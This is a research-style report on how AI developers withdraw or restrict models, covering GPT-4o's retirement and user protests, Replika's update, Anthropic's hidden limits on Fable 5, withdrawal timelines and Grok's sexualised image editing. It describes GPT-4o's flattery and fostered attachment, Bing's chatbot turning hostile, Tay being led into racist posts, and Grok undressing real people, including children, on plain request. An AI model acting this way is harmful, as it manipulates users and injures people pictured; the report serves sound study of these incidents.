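After the April 2025 rollback, GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August 7, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most accounts. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration.

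Within hours, users were protesting under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

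In September, Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had chosen. People who valued GPT-4o for emotional conversations could therefore be moved to another model during them.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. It said its newer models now had more personality and better support for creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

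The 0.1% figure makes the affected group look very small, partly because it is a share of all users. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so most people couldn't have chosen it. The group could still be large. If half of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% of them would be 400,000 people.

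Wu found more #keep4o posts around the February retirement than in August, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. It had given notice and believed its newer models were now good enough to replace GPT-4o. It also faced lawsuits over GPT-4o's design, although it didn't mention them in the announcement.

Four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that had matched the GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the newest fixed version available to developers as of August 2026 dated from November 2024. Neither ordinary users nor developers could get back the version most of the protesters had known.

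### Why people wanted GPT-4o back

Lai collected 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag between August 6 and 14, 2025, and two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% expressed dependence on it for work, and 6% expressed both. One user, who ran a creative business, called the sudden loss a huge blow. Others complained that GPT-5 was less creative, or that OpenAI had taken away a choice they were paying for.

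Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a protest about users' rights. This seems plausible, but the study can show only that posts about lost choice were more likely to mention rights, not that one led to the other.

Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, sorted them into categories Wu defined. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories.

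| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and emotional connection | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public values | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety in successive GPT models, suggests interpreting the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Wu's and Lai's results suggest it was both, since many people complained about the quality of the replacement.

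Wu's percentages are approximate. A human researcher independently sorted the reasons in 200 posts, and Wu compared the results with the majority vote of five AI models. Agreement on the six main reasons ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wu has not yet done the same check for the posts' demands, but in 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions. In 42% they wanted continued access, and in about 1% they wanted compensation or a similar remedy.

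Both samples consist largely of people who cared enough to protest. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and the 6,270 accounts in Wu's sample posted about ten times each. The studies therefore can't show what share of GPT-4o's users felt a serious loss, or how those users were doing a few months later. They do show that the reaction extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again.

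### Grief among Replika's users

There is better evidence about distress from Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) combined user surveys, forum posts and experiments.

In one survey, 101 people from Replika forums rated their relationship with the chatbot as closer and more satisfying than one with a close friend, though less so than one with a close family member. In another, 120 users rated how much they would mourn losing various things on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand.

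De Freitas and colleagues then analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts that mentioned mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts that mentioned refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023. Seasonal moods and ordinary irritation with updates are therefore unlikely explanations.

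The fivefold rise in the share of posts about mental health is harder to interpret. The researchers found these posts by searching for phrases such as "I feel alone", which people can use without being ill. Of 100 posts they read that seemed related to serious mental health effects, 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles, and 32 blamed them on changes to Replika. The total number of posts per day also quadrupled, so people who were already struggling may simply have become more likely to write about it.

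To test cause and effect more directly, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and rejecting. Average mourning was 8 out of 100 for the unchanged companion and 51 for the cold one. It was 39 when the company let users return to the old version after the cold update.

Technical improvements could also cause a sense of loss. In another experiment, with 302 users, mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed and 21 when the companion became better at understanding language. It averaged 40 when the companion could talk to thousands more people and was in love with over 600 of them. A developer that sees an update only as an upgrade may be surprised by the reaction, as OpenAI apparently was with GPT-5.

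These experiments are good evidence that a change in a companion's behaviour can make users feel a loss, but the participants were reacting to imagined updates. The forum data cover a real update, but they end in February 2023, before Luka let existing users restore their old chatbots. To measure lasting harm, researchers would need to follow the same people from before a removal until months after it, and compare them with similar people who kept their chatbot.

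### Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5

A developer can also take away part of what a model does without telling its users. From its launch on June 9, 2026, Fable 5 was designed to give weaker help with building frontier language models, including work such as designing AI chips and the systems that train a model across many machines. This limit was disclosed on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its tests and safeguards.

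According to the original text, quoted by Willison (2026), the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic planned to alter users' prompts, adjust the model's internal activity while it wrote an answer, or apply a small amount of extra training. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company feared helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most likely to ignore that ban.

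Researchers objected within hours to Anthropic's policy of secretly limiting Claude Fable 5's capabilities. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball calling it "secret sabotage". They objected largely to the secrecy, because someone who tested Fable 5 and got a poor answer couldn't know whether the model lacked the ability or had been limited. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared this would prevent academics from measuring the model's abilities properly.

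Late on June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, as blocked cybersecurity requests already did, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation of the tradeoff between visible and hidden safeguards. People can test a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic launch sooner and interfere with fewer harmless requests. Goldman reports that Anthropic now expected more false alarms while it improved the filters. Users doing harmless work would know when a filter had affected it, but this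 might happen more often.

Anthropic made its restriction on frontier AI work visible but kept it in place. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. The change also didn't address an objection from Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while stopping others from doing the same. Fortune (2026) quotes his alternative, in which the leading lab would agree not to use its top model for such work but everyone else could.

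The protest improved Fable 5 without defeating the safeguard's purpose, because the critics found a fault that Anthropic could fix separately. GPT-4o is a harder case, because the warmth its users wanted to keep may have been part of what was wrong with it.

### Whether the attachment is itself the harm

Some people would reply that grief over a chatbot is evidence that the product had already harmed its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* describes one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This attachment is then a safety problem because it makes a faulty model harder to withdraw. Wu quotes a blunter version from a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon".

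Research on Replika from before the 2023 change supports part of this reply. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the moral standing of AI, describes a study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 forum posts from 2017 to 2021. The study found patterns of emotional dependence that resembled dysfunctional human relationships. Some users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions that they had to look after. The later removal of erotic role-play can't have caused this dependence, though it may have exposed it.

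The August 2025 protest also kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for another six months. OpenAI had presented lower "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements, and GPT-5 handled mental health crises better in outside tests. The people who switched back to GPT-4o may well have included those most at risk from it. Nobody has published figures on how many of them were harmed in those months, and OpenAI may have reduced the danger by routing emotional conversations to other models.

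But people mourn both good and bad relationships, so grief can't show which kind they lost. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier experimental evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness, so some users probably lost a real benefit when Replika changed.

Even if a user's attachment to a chatbot is harmful, that doesn't by itself justify ending it overnight. The people who depend on a chatbot most are likely to suffer most when it disappears, which is a reason to withdraw it gradually. The case for removing a model quickly is much stronger when it is putting users in immediate danger, for example by encouraging self-harm, because every extra week carries a serious risk.

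### Notice, gradual removal and old versions

Critics of abrupt removal have proposed several compromises, and developers already use some of them for planned retirements.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 60 days for publicly released models | 15 days for GPT-4o in ChatGPT; advance notice of unstated length for API models |
| Gradual removal | Models keep working between the announcement and the retirement date | Some organisations keep older models for longer |
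| Access to old versions | Claude Opus 3 remains available to paying subscribers | GPT-4o returned for six months, then retired |
| Preserved weights | Kept for at least the company's lifetime | Not mentioned in the announcement of GPT-4o's retirement |

Notice mainly helps people who can use the time to test a replacement. It helps much less when users think no adequate replacement exists, a common complaint among GPT-4o users. In about 12% of the posts in Wu's sample that contained a demand, users asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or a better substitute.

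OpenAI gave organisations more time than individuals. According to OpenAI, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks) until April 3, 2026, seven weeks longer than individual subscribers. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, these customers can also turn on some older models for a limited period. The extra time makes sense for a company that has to rewrite its instructions and retrain its staff, but individual subscribers were probably more likely to be emotionally attached to GPT-4o.

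De Freitas and colleagues suggest letting users return to earlier versions of a companion. In their experiment, this option reduced mourning by about a quarter, but people still mourned more than when the companion had not changed. They conclude that it is better for companies to avoid changes that make a companion seem like someone else.

Keeping old models available is expensive. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the cost and complexity grow roughly in line with the number of models. A model with few users still needs computers ready to run it. Old versions also still have their old faults, so keeping them available makes more sense when a developer retires a model to save money than when it withdraws one for safety.

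Storing a model's weights costs much less than running it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily itself. When the company retires a model, it also writes a report and interviews the model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through this full process. The company's reasons for these steps include losses to users and research and possible risks to the models' own welfare.

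In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praises the policy as a first step but wants practical ways for people to keep using old models. Preserving weights doesn't help someone who misses a model today, but it makes it possible to bring the model back. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again but has not set a date.

In Wu's sample, about 3.5% of the posts that made a demand asked for long-term preservation or independent use, and some of these called for OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights. Releasing the weights would permanently meet these demands, but OpenAI could not withdraw GPT-4o again even if new evidence showed that it was more harmful than previously thought.

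## How fast companies reverse a release, and what sets the pace

GPT-4o's last subscribers got 15 days' notice of its retirement. People who lose a product because of a fault usually get none, because developers often act within days of the first complaints. But Apple took almost two months to suspend a faulty feature, and Character.AI took a year to announce that it would close its chats to teenagers. Four more short cases help explain these differences.

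### Four more withdrawals

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Users soon got it to post racist messages and deny the Holocaust, often just by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours. It blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to the BBC's *Tay*, and apologised that Friday. A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing and had to remove it again.

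Seven years later, Microsoft restricted a chatbot instead of shutting it down. It had opened a limited preview of the chatbot in its search engine, Bing, on February 7, 2023. The chatbot could turn hostile in long conversations, and it told a New York Times journalist that it loved him. After a week of testing, Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes copied the user's tone.

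On February 17 Microsoft capped Bing chat conversations at 5 turns (a turn is one question and its answer) and each user at 50 turns a day. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns. It soon relaxed the limits. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* reports the daily cap rose from 60 to 100 on February 24, and later to 120.

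Apple was much slower to reverse a release. In autumn 2024 it introduced an iPhone feature that used AI to summarize several notifications at once. On November 21 the feature turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested", and a journalist posted the screenshot. In December another summary made it look as if the BBC had reported that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the murder of a healthcare executive, had shot himself. The BBC announced on December 13 that it had complained to Apple, according to The Star's *BBC complains to Apple over fake news AI notification* (2024).

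The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple did not respond until January, and then promised only to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. After more criticism and another error, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that they returned in test software on July 22, 2025, in italics and only for users who opted in. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes a bright red warning that summarising "may change the meaning of original headlines". Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, had asked Apple to keep the feature off until there was zero risk of a false headline.

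In the last case, from summer 2025, ChatGPT users who created a public link to a conversation could tick a box that let search engines list it. On Wednesday, July 30, the magazine Fast Company reported that thousands of these conversations were appearing on Google, according to *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (Belanger, 2025). OpenAI at first called the labelling "sufficiently clear" (Fortune, 2025). The company announced on Thursday that it would remove the option and had disabled it by Friday morning, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare*.

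ChatGPT's sharing dialog had a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable". It was unticked by default, so some people were baffled that anyone could put a chat on Google by mistake. Willison (2025) defends the confused users in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, arguing that the label was jargon and that users could reasonably assume the box did something else, because so few people would want a private chat on Google.

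### The dates compared

The table is ordered from the fastest response to the slowest. It leaves out Replika because there is no firm date for the change to its chatbots, and Sora because OpenAI seems to have closed it mainly because of cost.

| Withdrawal | Launch | First public evidence | First step | Full removal | Return | Days, evidence to first step | Days, launch to full removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
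| Tay | Mar. 23, 2016 | Same day | Within 16 hours | Within 16 hours | None planned | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Fable 5's hidden limits | June 9, 2026 | June 9 | June 10 (announced) | Unknown | None | 1 | Unknown |
| Gemini's images of people | Feb. 1, 2024 | Feb. 21 | Feb. 22 | Feb. 22 | Aug. 28, 2024 | 1 | 21 |
| Searchable ChatGPT chats | Unknown | July 30, 2025 | July 31 | Aug. 1 | None | 1 | Unknown |
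| Galactica | Nov. 15, 2022 | Nov. 15 | Nov. 17 | Nov. 17 | None | 2 | 2 |
| Muse Image's use of Instagram accounts | July 7, 2026 | By July 8 | July 10 | July 10 | None | About 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4o update | Apr. 24, 2025 | Apr. 24 | Apr. 27 | Apr. 29 | None | 3 | 5 |
| ChatGPT's "Sky" voice | Sept. 25, 2023 | About May 13, 2024 | May 19 | May 19 | None | About 6 | 237 |
| ChatGPT's browsing | May 2023 | About June 26 | July 3 | July 3 | Sept. 27, 2023 | About 7 | 33 to 63 |
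| Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora | Sept. 30, 2025 | Early Oct. | Oct. 16 | Oct. 16 | None | Up to 16 | 16 |
| Apple's news summaries | Autumn 2024 | Nov. 21, 2024 | Jan. 16, 2025 | Jan. 2025 | July 22, 2025 (test software) | 56 | Unknown |
| Meta's characters for teenagers | Before Aug. 2025 | Aug. 2025 | By mid-Oct. 2025 | Early 2026 | None | Under 80 | Unknown |
| Bing's long chats | Feb. 7, 2023 | Nov. 23, 2022 | Feb. 17, 2023 | None (capped) | Eased by Feb. 24 | 86 | None |
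| Character.AI's chats for under-18s | 2023 or earlier | Oct. 2024 | Oct. 29, 2025 | Nov. 25, 2025 | None | Over 360 | Unknown |
| Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | None before removal | June 12 | June 12 | July 1, 2026 | None | 3 |

In nine of the fifteen cases, the developer took its first step within about a week. Character.AI's time to its first step would be shorter if the company made smaller safety changes before it limited teenagers' chat time.

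The measured time to reverse a release depends heavily on whether the count starts at launch or when the problem becomes public. Google suspended Gemini's images of people 21 days after launching them and one day after users started posting the faulty pictures. The first figure measures how long users could run into the fault, and the second measures how quickly Google reacted. For the Sky voice, the corresponding figures are 237 days and about 6 days.

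Microsoft's response to Bing's behaviour looks faster when counted from launch. The company capped conversations ten days after the preview opened, but a user had complained about similar behaviour in an older version of the chatbot 76 days before the opening. If that complaint doesn't count against the new version, Microsoft's response time was ten days or less, and Bing moves up to the middle of the table.

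### What sets the pace

Most of the quick responses involved a feature the company could switch off separately. OpenAI removed one checkbox and left the rest of ChatGPT alone, and Meta cut Muse Image's link to Instagram accounts but kept the image generator. Bing's hostility came from the model itself, so Microsoft couldn't switch it off separately and instead capped conversations at a third of the length at which it had noticed trouble. The cap also ended many harmless conversations, and some users complained that the chatbot had become useless.

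A company can turn off a feature fastest when the software runs on its own servers. Willison (2024) understands that Apple's summaries came from a small model on the phone. If so, Apple probably had to send out a software update to stop them, and the suspension did appear first in a test version of its next update. That could explain some days or weeks of delay, but not the weeks in which Apple did not answer the BBC.

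Having an older version ready keeps a product available during a rollback but doesn't necessarily make the rollback faster. OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o, so users had a working chatbot the whole time, but it took five days to remove the faulty update completely. Meta closed Galactica in less time, since switching something off is easier than replacing it. Google, which had no older version of its image feature to restore, suspended the feature in a day but took 188 days to announce its return. Apple's news summaries were gone for 187 days before they reappeared in test software.

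O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on a fallback with customers in advance, especially where an interruption could be dangerous. The fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. A developer with a fallback in place can act on weaker evidence, because a false alarm harms its customers less.

Some faults are also much easier to prove. One screenshot of a racist post from Tay was enough, whereas showing that a companion chatbot makes teenagers emotionally dependent takes months of conversations and an argument about cause and effect. Screenshots could also show the errors in Apple's summaries, yet Apple was slow to act, perhaps because those errors were harder to reproduce. Anybody could type the same request into Gemini and get another absurd picture, but an iPhone owner couldn't ask for the "Netanyahu arrested" summary again, and the BBC couldn't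 independently verify that screenshot. A company can more easily treat such errors as isolated mistakes.

Companies also seem slower to withdraw products that earn money, though they rarely publish what a single feature earns. The searchable-chat option probably earned OpenAI nothing. Character.AI stood to lose a whole group of customers in its teenagers, and Microsoft was presenting the chatbot as the future of Bing, so it had a strong reason to prefer a cap to shutting it down. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 is the clear exception. Anthropic closed its newest public model within about nine hours of the government's first call, presumably at great cost, because it was ordered to.

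Speed also depends on who has the authority to act. If Yann LeCun's account is right, Galactica's small team closed the demo without asking management, which would help explain why it took only two days. The OpenAI staff who found the April 2025 update to GPT-4o too flattering apparently had no power to stop its launch. O'Brien and colleagues describe Toyota's "Andon cord", which lets any worker stop the production line, and a similar system at Amazon, where customer service agents can pull a product from sale after reports of defects. O'Brien and colleagues want AI developers to put such rules in writing before an incident, including which measures should start automatically and who decides if senior managers are unavailable.

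There is a little evidence that preparation helps. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, credited it with reducing red tape when the company repaired the Bing chatbot, according to O'Brien and colleagues. He was judging his own company, and the repair came ten days after launch. But Microsoft changed the product for every user within days of publicly explaining the problem.

Wider authority also carries a risk, because if any engineer can shut down a model that hospitals or power companies use, one engineer's mistake can cause the kind of harm the procedure is meant to prevent. A sensible arrangement might let many people take small, reversible steps, such as lowering the limit on conversation length, but let only a few order a full shutdown.

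### Slow detection and slow decisions

A company can respond late because it doesn't know about a problem, or because it knows and doesn't act. The table can't show which, because its times start at the first public evidence of the problem rather than when someone at the company understood it.

Bing's chatbot may be an example of slow detection. On November 23, 2022, a user in India reported on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told her she was "irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Another user wanted the bot "removed or fixed completely" (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). The customer service representative who replied asked whether the post was about Bing. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and later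 acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

A different account makes the delay look more deliberate. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that Microsoft had spent months trying to fix aggressive responses, including some that users had posted on the forum in November. If that is right, somebody at Microsoft knew about the behaviour before the preview opened. Both accounts could be true if the engineers adjusting the model never told Parakhin about the complaints.

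Apple was slow mostly because it took a long time to decide. The BBC had complained by December 13, so Apple knew about the fault for at least 34 days before it suspended the summaries. It may have known earlier, because users could report a bad summary from their phones, but Apple has not disclosed how many did.

Google may also have decided slowly, despite its one-day response. If Solana's sources are right that the Gemini team was warned before the launch, Google had at least three weeks to correct the feature before the public noticed.

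Anthropic also knew about Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 before the public did, but kept the model running. Officials might consider that a slow response, while Anthropic would say it quickly decided not to withdraw the model. Whether inaction counts as delay depends on how serious the problem was.

Slow detection and slow decisions also need different remedies. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers collect user complaints, news reports and their own test results in one place, and have a clear process for escalating serious cases. This might have brought the Indian forum posts to Parakhin's attention. It would have done little for Apple, which already had a formal complaint from a major news organisation. A threshold set in advance would have been more useful to Apple, such as a rule to suspend the feature after two confirmed false headlines until somebody has investigated.

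### What the table can't settle

Fifteen cases are too few to separate these influences, which tend to occur together. For example, the searchable-chat option was easy to isolate, probably earned nothing and left plain evidence on Google, and any of these could explain why OpenAI withdrew it quickly. Most of the cases also became known through the press, which is probably more likely to report dramatic faults and quick reversals.

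The earliest dates are uncertain because there may be an earlier post about a fault that nobody has found. Larger collections of cases have the same problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, dates each one from when the harm began, if that is recorded, and otherwise uses the date listed in a database. The database date could be much later than the start of the harm, so measuring from it to a withdrawal would make some companies look faster than they were.

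The table also contains only problems that ended in a withdrawal or a restriction. If ten companies released a product with the same fault, and two withdrew it after two days while the other eight did nothing, the table would leave out those eight and show an average response time of two days.

The same problem recurred at other companies. Three weeks after Fast Company's report on ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) found conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok in Google's results, including one with instructions for making an illegal drug. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported that in July 2026 people found documents and small apps made by Claude users, including business plans and a plan for a clinical trial. Anthropic responded by explaining that these links were private until somebody posted them where a search engine could find them, and that it did not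 give search engines lists of them. Claude's users had not ticked a box about search results, so there was no equivalent option to remove, though a website can ask search engines not to list its pages.

Nobody keeps a full record of cases in which companies leave a release in place. The closest is the AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harm and has tagged companies' public responses since 2023. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found a tagged response for only 48 of the database's 962 incidents, or 5%. An incident counts as having a response if somebody responsible acknowledged it, even if they did not withdraw the product. The true share is probably higher, since the editors can tag only what people send them. But the paper also found that many incidents involving big technology companies drew few or no formal responses, even when it was clear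 which company had built and run the system.

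## Whether withdrawals follow public visibility or severity of harm

Most of the quickest reversals dealt with faults that anybody could see, such as Tay's racist posts and Gemini's inaccurate soldiers. The sceptics' argument from such cases has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies reverse mild but conspicuous faults within days.
2. Companies leave grave but hidden harms in place for months.
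3. Visibility therefore decides what companies withdraw, and severity does not.

Companies often reverse a release quickly when its faults are conspicuous, as with Galactica, Gemini and Muse Image, but not always. Apple left its news summaries running for eight weeks after the first embarrassing headline, and Meta kept BlenderBot online after the chatbot's racist remarks made the news.

The best example of a company leaving a less visible harm in place is the milder flattery that OpenAI left in GPT-4o for more than three months after the rollback. Character.AI is a weaker example. The harm to teenagers was hidden only until Sewell Setzer's family sued in October 2024, and the company kept the chats open to teenagers for another year despite newspaper coverage, which counts against the argument that withdrawals follow visibility.

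The conclusion wouldn't follow even if both premises were true. The mild faults may have been removed quickly because they were easier to fix or prove. A better test is a harm that is both severe and visible. If visibility determines withdrawals, such a harm should lead to a withdrawal at least as quick and complete as the one that followed historically inaccurate pictures of soldiers. Grok's image editing is the clearest case.

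### Grok's image editing

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, also owned the social network X at the time. People can use Grok privately through its app and website, or publicly by mentioning its account in a post on X. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, dates the image abuse to August 2025, when xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website. On X, users increasingly replied to other people's photos by asking Grok to undress the person pictured, and Grok posted the results publicly underneath.

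X offered users a feature for altering real photos on December 29, according to The Independent. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

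Most of the people in the pictures were not famous. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found recognisable public figures in only 6% of a sample of 20,000 images. Some targets were teenage girls who had posted pictures of themselves. Users didn't need a jailbreak, because Grok followed plain requests.

#### How many images

Four analyses measured the scale of Grok's sexualized images. Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to identify images of women and the other to identify sexual content, and people then reviewed a selection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images and counted a picture as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Bouchaud, of AI Forensics, used a Google model to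 classify the images and checked 100 of them by hand. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) published a count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Share of images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Dec. 31 to Jan. 8 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec. 29 to Jan. 8 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 11,400 |
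| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | Not given | 6,700 |
| Bouchaud | Dec. 25 to Jan. 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% | Not estimated |

The first two hourly figures are averages based on estimated totals of 1.8 million and three million images. The three rates differ by less than a factor of two, which is good agreement for such different definitions and periods.

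None of these methods could measure consent. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that some adult performers were asking Grok to undress them in their own photos to attract attention. One victim could also appear in many images. The number of people harmed is therefore smaller than the number of images, but nobody has published a good estimate of it.

The figure for children is less certain, though even the lowest figure here would be extremely serious. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and errors in judging age would widen that range. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire in a sample of the same size, mostly from before the surge.

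#### What X restricted and what remained

X first limited image generation on its platform to paying subscribers, without changing what the feature could do. Conger and colleagues date this change to January 8, while other sources date it to January 9. AI Forensics found that verified users had accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept generating images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by almost four-fifths.

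On January 14, X announced that no one could use Grok's account on X to make images of real people in revealing clothing anymore. People in minimal attire had appeared in about half of the images in AI Forensics' first sample, but in fewer than 10% by January 13 and 14. Most of that drop had happened by the time of the announcement, so X may already have tightened its filters, or people who wanted such images may have gone elsewhere when they had to pay.

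Conger and colleagues found that after the new block, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions also didn't cover Grok's own app or website. Euronews (2026) reports that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on January 19 and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Grok could therefore still produce such content, but the analysis doesn't show how much of its total use this made up.

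Later reports suggest the problem continued. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relays a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised pictures when users said the people in them had not consented. The article appeared in October but doesn't date the tests, so they can't show how Grok behaved that month.

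Grok's account posted an "apology" for sexualised images of two girls on December 28. From that date, X took about 12 days to restrict the feature and 17 to announce the block on revealing clothing. X acted much faster than Character.AI but slower than Google did with Gemini, and Google switched off images of people completely.

#### The investigations since

Regulators moved faster than they had in most earlier cases. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain itself (Ofcom, 2026). It began a formal investigation on January 12, the same day Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that Musk accused the UK of wanting to suppress free speech.

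The UK case is still open. Ofcom planned to audit Grok on X in February and March, using accounts its researchers controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom promises another update this year in its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which contains no finding yet on whether X broke the law. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

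The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 and had not announced an outcome by early December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined the three annual risk reports that X has had to publish under that law. X did not assess Grok in any of them, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a low risk.

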